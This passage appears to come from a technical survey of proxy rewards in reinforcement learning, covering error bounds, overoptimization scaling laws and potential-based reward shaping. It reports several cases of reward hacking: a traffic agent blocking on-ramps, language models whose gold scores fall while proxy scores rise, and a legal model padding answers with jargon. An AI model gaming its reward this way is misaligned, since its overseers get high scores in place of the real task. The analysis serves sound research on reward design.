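If the camera instead added 0.1 to the reward in every cell, both policies would gain 5 and the agent would still walk to cell 10. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) similarly notes that choosing the highest-scoring of several answers still gives the right one if every score is too high by the same amount. In a task whose length the agent controls, however, an extra 0.1 per step gives the agent an incentive to take longer. Errors can also cancel across steps, and the shaping methods in the next section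 are based on this.

Proxy errors do more harm in longer episodes when the task reward is sparse. If the true reward is dense and lies between 0 and 1 per step, the largest possible return grows with the horizon as fast as the bound on the loss does, so the loss is at most a fraction 2ε of that return. A sparse reward of 1 stays the same however long the episode is, while the bound keeps growing. In a corridor episode of 500 steps, the agent without a clock would give up 49.1 in proxy return to stand in cell 10, so the proxy's weight would have to be below about 0.02 for the reward of 1 to outweigh that loss.

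### Random noise and systematic error

If the reward has a random error at each step that averages zero and is independent of everything else, every policy's expected return stays the same, and so does the ranking of policies. The agent only needs more attempts to average out the noise.

Timor and colleagues work out the cost for REINFORCE, a basic algorithm that makes actions more likely in proportion to the return that followed them. The noise leaves the average direction of each update correct and adds a variance of at most

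σ²HW² / (K(1 − γ)²),

where σ² is the variance of the noise, H the number of steps, K the number of attempts averaged in one update, and W a measure of how sensitively the policy responds to its parameters. Doubling the typical size of the noise quadruples σ², and four times as many attempts make up for it. It can therefore make sense to buy cheap, noisy rewards. In one of their examples, paying for cleaner rewards is worthwhile only if doubling the price more than halves the noise variance.

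More attempts don't remove a systematic error. If the reward is off by b(s, a) whenever the agent takes action a in state s, then the average squared error of the update is

(variance of one attempt)/K + (size of the bias gradient)².

Moving the policy along the bias gradient makes it collect more of the error. Increasing K shrinks only the first term. If the total error is the same for every policy, the bias gradient is zero, which agrees with the conclusion about E(π).

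Random noise in a measurement can become a systematic error in the reward. Suppose a new camera in the corridor locates the goal afresh at each step, reading 9 two-thirds of the time and 12 one-third of the time. The average reading is 10, the goal's true cell. But the proxy uses the distance to each reading, and distance ignores direction, so low and high readings don't cancel out. The average reward is −0.1 in cell 9, where the distance is 0 or 3, and about −0.133 in cell 10, where it is 1 or 2, so the agent parks on cell 9 again.

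Averaging the readings before computing the distance would solve this problem, but averaging the rewards doesn't. The same can happen with any nonlinear formula, such as the 1 − tanh(10d) that *Dense2Sparse* computes from an estimated distance d. That estimate also comes from a fixed neural network that makes the same error whenever it sees the same image, so its errors are not independent noise.

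A pass-or-fail reward can't have zero-mean noise either, because an error can only lower the score of a right answer and only raise that of a wrong one. Suppose a checker passes wrong answers with probability u and fails right ones with probability v. A model that is right with probability p then earns on average

u + (1 − u − v)p.

If the error rates u and v sum to less than 1, a correct answer still earns more reward on average than a wrong one, but the gap is smaller than it would be without errors. With both rates at 10%, it shrinks from 1 to 0.8. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) finds that errors of this kind weaken the learning signal in GRPO and make training settle at a worse point, rather than only slowing it down.

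If the checker accepts wrong answers at a known rate u and rejects correct ones at a known rate v, the designer can subtract u from each reward and divide by 1 − u − v, which restores the correct average. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (2018) uses such unbiased estimates and analyses when they let the agent reach the best policy. The correction assumes that the checker is equally unreliable for all answers. If one style of wrong answer passes more often than others, the error is systematic and the model can learn that style.

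### Why a low average error is not enough

The ε in the bound is the largest error anywhere, but a test on recorded data measures only the average error in the situations the data cover.

Suppose a warehouse robot can get a true reward of 1 per step by working. Its proxy matches the true reward except in one corner, where it gives 5 per step for doing nothing. In the recorded data the robot is in that corner for one step in 1,000, so the average error is only 0.005. But an agent that maximises the proxy drives to the corner and stays there, losing nearly all of its true return.

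Let C be the coverage number from the previous section, so that neither π* nor π̂ takes any action in any state more than C times as often as that pair occurs in the recorded data. If the average error on that data is δ, the loss is at most 2Cδ/(1 − γ). In the warehouse C is about 1,000, so this limit is 10 per step, which is too high to be useful.

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) build their definition of reward hacking on this observation. They start from a base policy that represents ordinary behaviour, and call a reward a proxy if it correlates with the true reward in the situations that policy encounters. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. The definition sets no limit on the proxy's error, because they found that in many realistic cases a proxy can be arbitrarily wrong in some states.

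One example is a traffic simulator in which the agent controls a few cars among human drivers. The true reward is based on total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary driving, higher speeds correlate with shorter commutes. The trained agent, however, blocks the on-ramps, so traffic on the highway moves freely while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely. Human drivers rarely do this, so the correlation had never been tested under those conditions.

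The same thing happened in all five of their environments. The table gives true rewards, where higher is better and each figure for a trained policy is a median of five runs:

| Environment | Base policy | Trained on proxy | Proxy plus best penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
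| Blood glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model answers | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not run |
| Watering tomatoes on a grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The penalty in the fourth column discourages the agent from straying from the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues tried several kinds, and the table shows the best for each environment. In theory, the right quantity to penalise is χ², which compares how often the new policy and the base policy visit each state and take each action there. They prove that

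true gain ≥ (1/ρ) × [proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²)χ²)],

where ρ is the correlation under the base policy and both gains are in standard deviations of the per-step reward.

If the proxy's correlation with the true reward is 0.9 and the new policy concentrates on situations that make up a fifth of the base policy's experience, χ² is 4, and a proxy gain of more than 0.87 standard deviations guarantees a true improvement. If those situations make up only 1% of the base policy's experience, χ² is 99, and the proxy gain must exceed 4.3 standard deviations for the same guarantee.

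The penalty prevented the collapse in every environment, but it also limits how much the agent can improve. In the pandemic simulation, the best penalised agent was only slightly better than the base policy and far worse than an agent trained on the true reward. Staying close to ordinary behaviour rules out good behaviour that looks very different from it.

Learned rewards have the same weakness. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) examined rewards learned alongside a policy in a maze experiment. Those policies performed reasonably in the maze where they trained, but new policies trained from scratch on the finished rewards did poorly, apparently because the rewards were adequate only along the routes the original policies took.

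Razin and colleagues warn that a reward model's accuracy on a standard benchmark can mislead if the benchmark answers differ from those the language model produces during training. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy.

Some large errors, however, do little harm. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that, for a simplified language model, wrong scores on sufficiently improbable outputs barely affect training. But the cutoff for "sufficiently improbable" becomes exponentially stricter the longer training lasts, so the guarantee eventually lapses.

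They also show that an error can help. A model that often produces a mediocre output can get stuck on it for a very long time, and scoring that output too low pushes the model towards better ones. Such an error speeds up learning but can't raise final performance above the best true return. For the same reason, partial credit can be harmful if the starting model is much more likely to produce partly correct outputs than fully correct ones.

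### A plateau, or a peak and then a decline

As training continues, the true return may rise to the ceiling and stay there, or it may overshoot the ceiling and then fall back.

In the corridor under reward replacement, task success rises and then falls during training, while the oracle return climbs steadily to −8.6 and levels off. If a half-trained agent makes the proxy's preferred move half the time and a random move otherwise, it hovers around cell 9 and ends up in cell 10 in about 16% of episodes, compared with 5% for an agent that moves entirely at random. The fully trained agent never leaves cell 9 and succeeds in 0% of episodes. A designer who tracked only the oracle return would miss this fall in task success.

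*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains the decline geometrically. It represents each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each state. The points for all possible policies fill a solid with flat faces. Each reward function corresponds to a direction, and a policy's return is how far its point lies along that direction.

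Training on a proxy moves the point in the proxy's direction. If that direction is less than 90° from the true reward's, the true return almost always rises at first. But once the point reaches a face of the solid, it can only move along that face, and moving in the direction that still increases the proxy return may reduce the true return.

They measured how often the true return rises and then falls in small environments such as grids and trees, where a computer can calculate the policies directly. This happened in 19.3% of the experiments. That figure doesn't carry over to practice, because they generated the true rewards at random and made the proxies by blending them with other random rewards. The experiments do show that the decline can happen without a neural network or a clever agent.

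Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, earlier studied more realistic tasks, including versions of the traffic, pandemic and glucose simulations above. They wrote nine faulty proxies and gave agents increasing optimising power, mainly by enlarging their neural networks. The true reward dropped in five of the nine cases.

The drop was abrupt in four of these. Small networks in the traffic simulator learned to merge cars from the ramp with little disruption, while larger ones stopped merging altogether. Extrapolating from the small networks would not have predicted this. Longer training had a similar effect in an Atari game, where the true reward first rose with the proxy and later fell.

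The standard measurements for language models come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgments are expensive, so they let a fixed "gold" reward model stand in for people and trained proxy reward models on its labels. A later paper, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), gives their formula for the gold reward as

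gain = d(a − b log d).

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's outputs have moved from those of the starting model, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model and its data. The gain peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), where its slope is zero. It falls back to zero when d is e ≈ 2.7 times its value at the peak, which corresponds to a KL divergence about 7.4 times as large.

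Penalising the KL divergence during training did not change how much gold reward the model had at a given divergence, according to the forum summary *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. The penalty could stop the model before its gold reward declined, but it did not raise the peak.

Recent training runs show the same pattern with other kinds of proxy. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) used rewards based on rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. In the medical experiment, the gold score on a separate benchmark peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and was lower by step 600, although the proxy score had climbed to 72%. In the science experiment, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

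A model trained for legal reasoning in *Better Call Reward* (2026) declined much earlier. Its accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% at step 15 to 44% at step 30 and 33% at step 45 of a 476-step run, while the proxy reward rose. Samples of 84 are small, but the decline is clear in the full comparison of 320 questions, where 141 answers went from right to wrong during training and only four went from wrong to right. The answers also became longer and contained more citations and legal jargon.

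How much would a better proxy help? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured how the peak depends on the amount of data behind the proxy. In their model, the best achievable gain is at most

σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2qM)}),

where M is the number of comparisons between answers in the training data, K the permitted KL divergence, σ the spread of true rewards, and q the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Up to a point, moving further from the starting model helps. Beyond it, the data is the limit, and only more comparisons can raise the gain.

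At this limit, true reward levels off rather than declining. In the model, a proxy equal to the average true reward given the data can't cause a decline, because any policy's expected proxy reward equals its expected true reward. A decline can occur only if the proxy rates some answers higher than the data supports.

They then trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. The peak gain closely followed √(log M). A plain logarithm fitted almost as well for their smallest proxy, and returns diminish sharply under either fit. If the gain were proportional to √(log M), this 500-fold increase in data would raise it by about 40%. They obtained these results by selecting and reweighting finished answers, and have not yet tested the law on a model trained by reinforcement learning.

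## Adding a proxy without changing which policy is best

In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They gave it extra reward for moving towards the goal but no penalty for moving away. It learned to ride in circles, because it earned reward on the part of each lap that brought it closer and lost none on the way back. Measuring the distance more accurately wouldn't have helped, because the problem was the missing penalty.

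Suppose a lap takes the bicycle 10 m closer to the goal and then 10 m back. If the agent earns 1 for each metre it moves closer, it earns 10 per lap for as long as it keeps circling. If it also loses 1 for each metre it moves away, a lap earns nothing, and the agent earns a positive total only by ending up closer to the goal. Ng, Harada and Russell generalised this idea in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). According to Bahrpeyma, the bicycle example motivated their work.

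### The theorem and its proof

Let Φ be any function that gives each state a score, called its potential. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, the shaping reward is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The theorem is that R + F has exactly the same best policies as the task reward R, whatever Φ is. To prove it, add up the discounted shaping rewards along an attempt that passes through states s₀, s₁, …, s_T:

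[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

Every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the task never ends, γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, then γ^T Φ(s_T) shrinks to zero as T grows. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same amount, and their entire ranking stays the same.

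A loop can still earn shaping reward at individual steps. With γ = 0.99 and a potential of −100, an agent that stands still earns 0.99 × (−100) + 100 = 1 at every step. Over an endless task, this adds up to a discounted total of 100, but every other policy from the same start also collects 100. As Bahrpeyma points out, the theorem rules out an advantage from looping, which is a weaker claim than that loops earn nothing.

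Ng, Harada and Russell also proved the converse. If F is not a potential difference, then for some transition probabilities and task reward, the policy that is best with F added is worse at the original task. Potential differences are therefore the only safe form for an added reward that depends only on the current move when the designer knows nothing about the task. Other forms may still be harmless in a particular task. The corridor's dense proxy is not a potential difference, but an agent that knew how many steps remained could still succeed with any proxy weight below 10.

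The converse also does not rule out rewards that depend on the agent's history. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that keeps a bonus from changing which policy is best by subtracting it again, adjusted for discounting, before the episode ends. The method requires that the bonus at each step not depend on later actions. In two small grid tasks, it kept agents from settling on a suboptimal policy and sometimes sped up training.

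### Which errors cancel

The previous section limited the loss from a proxy by its largest error at any step. That limit can count errors that do no harm. Suppose the proxy r̂ differs from the true reward r as follows:

r̂ = r + [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + e.

In an endless task, the part in brackets shifts every policy's return equally, so only the remainder e can change the ranking. If e never exceeds ε in size, the loss is at most 2ε/(1 − γ), however large the potential difference is. This holds even if the proxy replaces the true reward.

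The form of an error therefore matters more than its size. Suppose a faulty sensor adds 1,000 to the reward whenever a robot enters a certain room and subtracts 1,000 when it leaves. Without discounting, these errors cancel in any episode that starts and ends outside the room. The two loops in the previous section had errors of only 0.1, but an agent that kept going round loop B collected an extra 0.1 at every step, and no later error cancelled it.

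With γ = 1, a potential difference sums to zero around any closed loop. The corridor's proxy error is not a potential difference, because standing still is a one-step loop and adds an error of +0.1 in cell 9 and −0.1 in cell 10.

A constant error can also be a potential difference. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, note that adding c to every reward is the same as using the constant potential c/(γ − 1). With c = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, that potential is −10 in every state. The extra reward leaves the best policy unchanged only if the agent can't change how long the episode lasts.

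Reward distances use the same idea to compare two reward functions without training an agent on either. A simple subtraction would report a large difference between rewards that lead to identical behaviour. EPIC (equivalent-policy invariant comparison), which Gleave and colleagues introduced in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, first converts each reward R into a standard form:

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

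Here E is an average over states S and S′ and actions A, drawn from distributions the user chooses. If R is a potential difference, the terms cancel and C is zero. Two rewards that differ only by a potential difference therefore have the same standard form. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms, which removes differences of scale, and reports the distance √((1 − ρ)/2). The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

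Gleave and colleagues prove that this distance limits how much return an agent can lose by optimising one reward instead of the other. But a small distance does not rule out a serious error. With all cells weighted equally, the corridor's dense proxy and its oracle reward have a correlation of 0.985 and a distance of 0.086, yet the proxy's best policy always fails the task. EPIC averages over all the cells, while success depends on how the proxy ranks just two of them.

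### The last step of an episode

The proof relied on γ^T Φ(s_T) shrinking to zero. In an episode that ends, it usually doesn't, and the agent can influence which state it ends in. Forbes and colleagues write the shaped return of an N-step episode as

task return + γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

In the corridor, the camera places the goal at cell 9, so a natural potential is Φ(s) = −2|s − 9|. Rewards are not discounted, and the agent starts in cell 0, where the potential is −18.

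| Final cell | Final potential | Shaping reward | Task reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | kept at 0 | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| 10 | kept at −2 | 16 | 1 | 17 |
| 9 | set to 0 | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| 10 | set to 0 | 18 | 1 | 19 |

If the final potential is kept, the agent gets more reward by stopping in cell 9, even though the shaping reward has the form that the theorem requires. Grześ (2017) showed that setting the potential to zero at the end of every episode restores the guarantee. In the corridor, the agent then loses 2 when it steps from cell 9 to cell 10 but gets it back on the last step.

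Even without the refund, the potential would have been harmless if it had fallen by less than 1 per cell, because the agent is penalized only once for being in the wrong place. When the proxy itself was added at every step, an agent without a clock was penalized in 41 steps, so the limit was only about 0.024 per cell.

Müller and Kudenko (2025) note that the zero rule also applies when a time limit cuts an episode off. However, many learning algorithms treat a time limit as an interruption and add an estimate of the return still to come. The task is then effectively endless, so the final potential should not be set to zero.

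### What a wrong potential costs

A wrong potential can't lower the ceiling, but it can increase the learning shortfall. The clearest account of why comes from Wiewiora (2003), who studied Q-learning. This algorithm keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a), one for the return from each action in each state. After each move it compares its estimate with what happened, and corrects the estimate by a fraction of the difference. With shaping, the difference is

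r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a),

where the maximum is over actions. Rearranged, this is

r + γ max [Q(s′, ·) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)].

An unshaped learner would compute the same difference if its estimates were Q + Φ. So a shaped learner whose table starts at zero behaves like an unshaped learner whose initial estimate for every action in state s is Φ(s). This equivalence holds for a table and a fixed potential, provided the agent chooses actions by comparing their estimates and not by their absolute size.

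Potential-based shaping therefore acts as an initial guess at the values, which experience gradually corrects. In the corridor, the agent's initial estimate for cell 10 is 2 lower than for cell 9. The agent has to visit cell 10 often enough to correct that estimate, and a worse potential would take longer to correct.

Ng, Harada and Russell suggested using the true best values as the potential, Φ = V*. The best action in each state then earns a shaped reward of 0 and every other action earns less. Müller and Kudenko (2025) found that even this potential can fail to help, depending on the agent's starting values. In a grid of 25 by 25 cells, their agent learned the route quickly when its table of values started at 0, but hadn't learned it after 100,000 steps when the table started at 1 or −1. When the table started at 1, every action at first turned out worse than its starting value, so the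 agent had to keep trying all of them. With a start of −1, whichever action the agent tried first looked better than the rest, and it tended to stick with that action.

Changing the initial Q-values is hard with a neural network, so they add a constant to the potential instead. If all estimates start at Q₀, trying an action for the first time raises its estimated value only if the shaped reward exceeds (1 − γ)Q₀. When the task gives −1 per step and Q₀ is 0, this threshold is 0, and even a good move usually earns a shaped reward below it. Adding b/(γ − 1) to every potential raises the shaped reward of each ordinary step by b, so b = 1 cancels the −1.

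In theory, the constant has no effect on which policy is best. In practice, it often decided whether the agent learned anything. In a grid task with a reward of 1 at the goal, only the matching constant led to the best policy within 250,000 steps, for each of three starting tables. They then trained DQN, a version of Q-learning with a neural network, on two standard control tasks:

- In Mountain Car, a weak car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley and earns −1 per step. The potential was the car's speed. Only b = 0 and b = 1 solved the task reliably, and b = 1 did best.
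- In Cart Pole, the agent balances a pole and earns +1 per step. The potential was higher the more upright the pole was. Agents with b at or below 0 learned faster than unshaped agents, but performance stayed near zero with any b above 0.

The zero potential at the end of an episode probably explains the failures in Cart Pole. With γ = 0.99, b = 1 lowers every potential by 100, so the agent earns about 100 in shaping reward as soon as the pole falls. Keeping it upright earns just as much in the long run, but only about 1 per step, and an inexperienced agent encounters the immediate reward first. Something similar happened in a grid task with a reward of −1 per step. In some runs with the matching constant, the agent learned very quickly, while in others it kept returning to a cell where an earlier episode had run out of time and earned it a large bonus.

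Discounting can also make the shaping reward negative for a small improvement when the potential is positive, because γΦ(s′) may be less than Φ(s). Suppose the potential is a robot's progress, which rises steadily from 0 to 1 over 500 steps, or 0.002 per step. With γ = 0.99, the shaping reward turns negative once progress passes about 20%, even though the robot is still improving.

### Shaping a running robot

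Robotics researchers sometimes avoid this by leaving γ out of the shaping term. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid robot to run at a commanded speed. They compared three rewards, with ten training runs each. The first had only basic terms, such as speed and smoothness. The second added direct rewards for an upright body, the right height and symmetrical legs. The third added those three terms as potentials instead.

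Potential-based shaping made learning only slightly faster. Its main advantage was that it worked with a much wider range of weights, which made it easier to tune. Earlier studies, mostly on grids and other simple systems, had reported stronger support for potential-based shaping.

Jeon and colleagues found that training was far more stable with γ = 1 in the shaping term, while the learner itself kept a discount factor of 0.99. They acknowledge that this gives up the guarantee. How much it gives up follows from splitting the term:

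Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′).

The part in brackets is harmless, except at the last step of an episode. The rest is direct shaping at a hundredth of its usual strength. That may be why the weights mattered so little, since even a weight ten times too large would leave only a tenth of the direct reward. Over a long episode, the remainder can still reduce task return by up to the full range of the potential. This loss is small if the task gives a large reward at every step, as in running, but it could be the entire return if the only task reward is a single 1 for success.

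### A robot reward model that claims invariance

In *Robo-Dopamine*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) add a dense proxy to such single success rewards. They trained a vision-language model on more than 3,400 hours of video to estimate a task's progress from camera images, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their robots learn from a success reward plus γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is the estimated progress. The researchers say that adding this term leaves the best policy unchanged.

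They warn against the simpler reward Φ(s′) − Φ(s), which they say teaches a robot to stop at a "good-enough" state. The split above shows that this incentive comes from the remainder, which rewards high progress at every step. But the remainder is largest at full progress, so a robot that could finish safely would still do so. It has a reason to stop early only if continuing is risky, for example because it might drop the part while trying to insert it, or if the estimator rates a near miss too highly.

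In an experiment on three real tasks, success fell from 85.0% to 41.3% without the policy-invariant shaping. However, the simpler reward analysed in the paper also lacks a separate success reward. If the experiment used it in that form, this may account for some of the drop.

Their formula has the right form and γ, but their proof assumes the episode never ends, and the formula treats the last step like any other. Real episodes end, so the guarantee also requires the final potential to be zero.

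To see what could go wrong, suppose time is about to run out and the robot is holding a part at 0.9 progress. If it tries to insert the part, it succeeds with probability p and otherwise drops the part, which lowers progress to 0.2. If we ignore one step of discounting and the potential of the current state, which is the same either way, holding still is worth 0.9. Trying is worth 2p + 0.2(1 − p), because success earns both the reward of 1 and a final potential of 1. The robot should therefore try only if p is above 39%, whereas under the task reward alone it should try whenever p is above zero.

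The progress estimate also depends partly on the previous estimate, so the same scene can have different potentials depending on how the robot got there. This is a less serious problem because the potentials still cancel along each attempt, as long as the robot uses the same potential for a state when it arrives and when it leaves.

The most important limitation is that the success reward depends on the same model. To let robots learn without constant supervision, Tan and colleagues award success when the model estimates progress of at least 0.95. The theorem guarantees that shaping preserves which policies are optimal under the designer's task reward, but not that this reward identifies success correctly. If the model scores a near miss at 0.96, a policy can be optimal under the training reward without finishing the task. In a separate test on 180 recorded attempts, the model correctly classified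 167 as successes, partial successes or failures.

The results are still good:

| Setting | Reward | Final success | Episodes to reach 80% of final success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, 10 tasks | Sparse | 79.9% | 560 |
| Simulation, 10 tasks | Robo-Dopamine | 81.0% | 395 |
| Real robots, 8 tasks | Sparse | 68.0% | 183 |
| Real robots, 8 tasks | Robo-Dopamine | 95.2% | 150 |

In simulation, the two rewards led to about the same final success, and the shaped agent reached it sooner, as the theorem would predict. The larger gap on real robots doesn't contradict the theorem, because the sparse agents may have needed more training than they got.

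### Learning a potential from unreliable labels

Making the potential wrong on purpose tests the theorem more directly. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, learn a potential by showing a small vision-language model pairs of images and asking which is closer to the goal. In one experiment, they took the answers from exact measurements instead of the model and flipped a chosen share of them. A simulated robot arm then learned to open a door, with 20 runs for each error rate.

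Learning was clearly faster when at least 60% of the answers were right. When fewer than half were right, the agent tended to do worse than an unshaped one early in training. But even with every answer wrong, it learned to do well under the sparse reward and eventually overtook the unshaped agent. Müller and Kudenko suggest that even misdirected shaping may have made the arm explore more efficiently.

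They also compared their method with RL-VLM-F, which learns a reward from similar comparisons. They added that reward directly to the sparse one, without turning it into a potential difference. On two of five tasks, the two methods improved on the sparse reward by similar amounts. On the other three (pressing a button, turning on a burner and flipping a light switch), the direct reward interfered with learning and could leave the agent with a suboptimal policy. Both methods used imperfect labels and differed mainly in whether the learned reward was added directly or as a potential difference. Each result is an average of only five runs, but the comparison is good evidence that this difference affects how well the agent learns.

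The potential in this method changes during training, as the model labels more images. Devlin and Kudenko (2012) proved that the guarantee survives if each state's potential is the one in force when the agent is there:

F = γΦ_new(s′) − Φ_old(s).

The terms then cancel as before, although shaping is no longer equivalent to a fixed first guess.

Shaping needs more care in algorithms that store and reuse old experience. Bahrpeyma warns that combining a stored potential for s with a newer one for s′ breaks the cancellation. Müller and Kudenko recompute both with the latest potential after every update, so each version of the shaped reward has the same best policy as the original reward. The reward still keeps changing during training, and the theorem doesn't cover how well a neural network learns under those changes.

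### Giving up the guarantee on purpose

In *World Potential Model*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) start from the same formula but deliberately keep the potentials from cancelling. They train language models on household tasks in one text-based environment and science experiments in another. A separate pretrained model estimates progress by comparing the situation with a list of milestones.

The shaping reward at each step uses γ, but the return adds up later rewards with a smaller discount factor, γρ. The potential k steps ahead therefore keeps a weight of

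γ(1 − ρ)(γρ)^(k−1).

With γ = 1 and ρ = 0.5, for example, the next three potentials have weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. An action earns more credit if progress comes soon after it and lasts. At ρ = 1 these weights are zero, so only the first and last potentials remain. Zhao and colleagues say that their version does not have the classical guarantee.

It beat training on the final outcome alone in all six combinations of model and environment, by 3.1 to 8.3 percentage points. Some or all of the gain may come from judging steps separately, because the outcome-only method gives every action in an attempt the same credit. A comparison with ρ = 1 would help show how much, if anything, the agent gains by giving up the guarantee.

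## Trading proxy error against learning time

A guarantee about the best policy matters little if training ends long before the agent finds that policy. The training budget at which a sparse reward overtakes a faster proxy depends on how quickly the agent learns with each reward, as well as the best performance it can reach with each.

### Where two learning curves cross

Suppose an agent's success rate after n training episodes is

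C − A/√n,

where C is the ceiling and A is larger for slower learning. (Negative values count as zero.) The dense proxy has C = 0.9 and A = 2, and the sparse reward has C = 1 and A = 20. These numbers are only an illustration and don't come from an experiment.

| Training episodes | Success with dense proxy | Success with sparse reward |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 80.0% | 0% |
| 2,500 | 86.0% | 60.0% |
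| 10,000 | 88.0% | 80.0% |
| 32,400 | 88.9% | 88.9% |
| 100,000 | 89.4% | 93.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 89.8% | 98.0% |

The curves cross where 0.1 = 18/√n, so n = 180² = 32,400. In general, the crossing is at

n = [(A_sparse − A_dense) / (C_sparse − C_dense)]².

The crossing point depends on a square, so small changes can move it a long way. Halving the gap between the ceilings, from 0.1 to 0.05, moves it to 129,600 episodes. Halving A for the sparse reward, perhaps with a better exploration method, moves it to 6,400. Halving A for the proxy only moves it to 36,100, so once learning with a proxy is fast, making the proxy more accurate extends its useful range far more than making learning faster still. With potential-based shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged, both ceilings are 1 and the curves never cross, so the reward with the smaller A stays ahead.

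Real learning curves can have other shapes. An agent trained on a sparse reward may learn nothing until its first few successes. A delay of 20,000 episodes before its curve starts would move the crossing to about 53,900 episodes. If the proxy-trained agent peaks and then gets worse, the crossing comes earlier.

The illustration also assumes the sparse learner would eventually reach its ceiling, which is doubtful for long tasks. Q-learning and similar methods base each estimate on the next one, so errors can build up over many steps. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) compared two versions of DQN on a simple task with two actions per state. The standard version, which looks one step ahead before relying on its own estimate, made large errors and struggled with long horizons under every setting tried. If such errors made the sparse learner level off at 90%, it would never overtake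 the proxy in the table.

### A setting between the two rewards

A designer can also choose something between the two curves. Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning (HuRL), the method of Cheng and colleagues, does this with its heuristic h(s), the guess at each state's best value, and its weight λ. Ordinarily, the value of an action is its immediate reward plus γ times the value V of the next state. HuRL replaces a share 1 − λ of that future value with the guess:

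r + (1 − λ)γE[h(s′)] + λγE[V(s′)],

where E averages over the possible next states. The agent therefore trains on the reward r + (1 − λ)γE[h(s′)] with the discount factor λγ.

At λ = 1, the guess has no effect. At λ = 0, the discount factor λγ is zero, so the agent picks the action with the highest r + γE[h(s′)] and relies on the guess for everything after that. For values of λ between 0 and 1, it looks ahead roughly 1/(1 − λγ) steps.

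HuRL is closely related to potential-based shaping. Adding γh(s′) − h(s) to the reward and lowering the learner's discount factor from γ to λγ gives a problem with the same best policies as HuRL's. The World Potential Model method in the previous section weights later potentials in the same way, with ρ in place of λ. In an endless task, all the bias comes from shortening the horizon.

### Splitting the loss exactly

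Let Ṽ be a value in the altered problem, d₀ the distribution of starting states, and d^π the distribution of states that policy π visits, with later visits discounted. Cheng and colleagues prove that for any policy π,

V*(d₀) − V^π(d₀) = regret + bias,

regret = λ[Ṽ*(d₀) − Ṽ^π(d₀)] + [(1 − λ)/(1 − γ)] × [Ṽ*(d^π) − Ṽ^π(d^π)],

bias = [V*(d₀) − Ṽ*(d₀)] + [γ(1 − λ)/(1 − γ)] × E[h(s′) − Ṽ*(s′)].

The last average is over the moves that π makes. If π is the best policy for the altered problem, the regret is zero and the bias equals the loss due to the ceiling. For a half-trained policy, the bias also depends on the states that policy visits, so dividing the loss into bias and regret differs slightly from dividing it into ceiling and learning shortfall. At λ = 1 the altered problem is the original one, so the bias is zero and all the loss is regret.

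To keep the second regret term small, the agent must act well in every state it visits, even though rewards beyond the next few steps barely count in the altered problem. At λ = 0, an algorithm that maximised only the return from the starting state would learn a good first action but nothing about the second action. Q-learning avoids this because it learns a value for actions in every state it encounters.

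### How much bias a wrong guess causes

Suppose the heuristic is within ε of the true best value in every state, after adding whatever constant gives the closest fit. Cheng and colleagues then give the bound

bias ≤ [(1 − λγ)² / (1 − γ)²] × ε.

At λ = 1 this still allows a bias of ε, although the bias there is exactly zero. The slack comes from the last few steps of the proof. An earlier line simplifies to

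bias ≤ 2γ(1 − λ)ε / (1 − γ),

which is smaller and does vanish at λ = 1. With γ = 0.99, the two compare as follows:

| λ | Approximate look-ahead | Published bound | Tighter bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 step | 10,000ε | 198ε |
| 0.5 | 2 steps | 2,550ε | 99ε |
| 0.95 | 17 steps | 35ε | 9.9ε |
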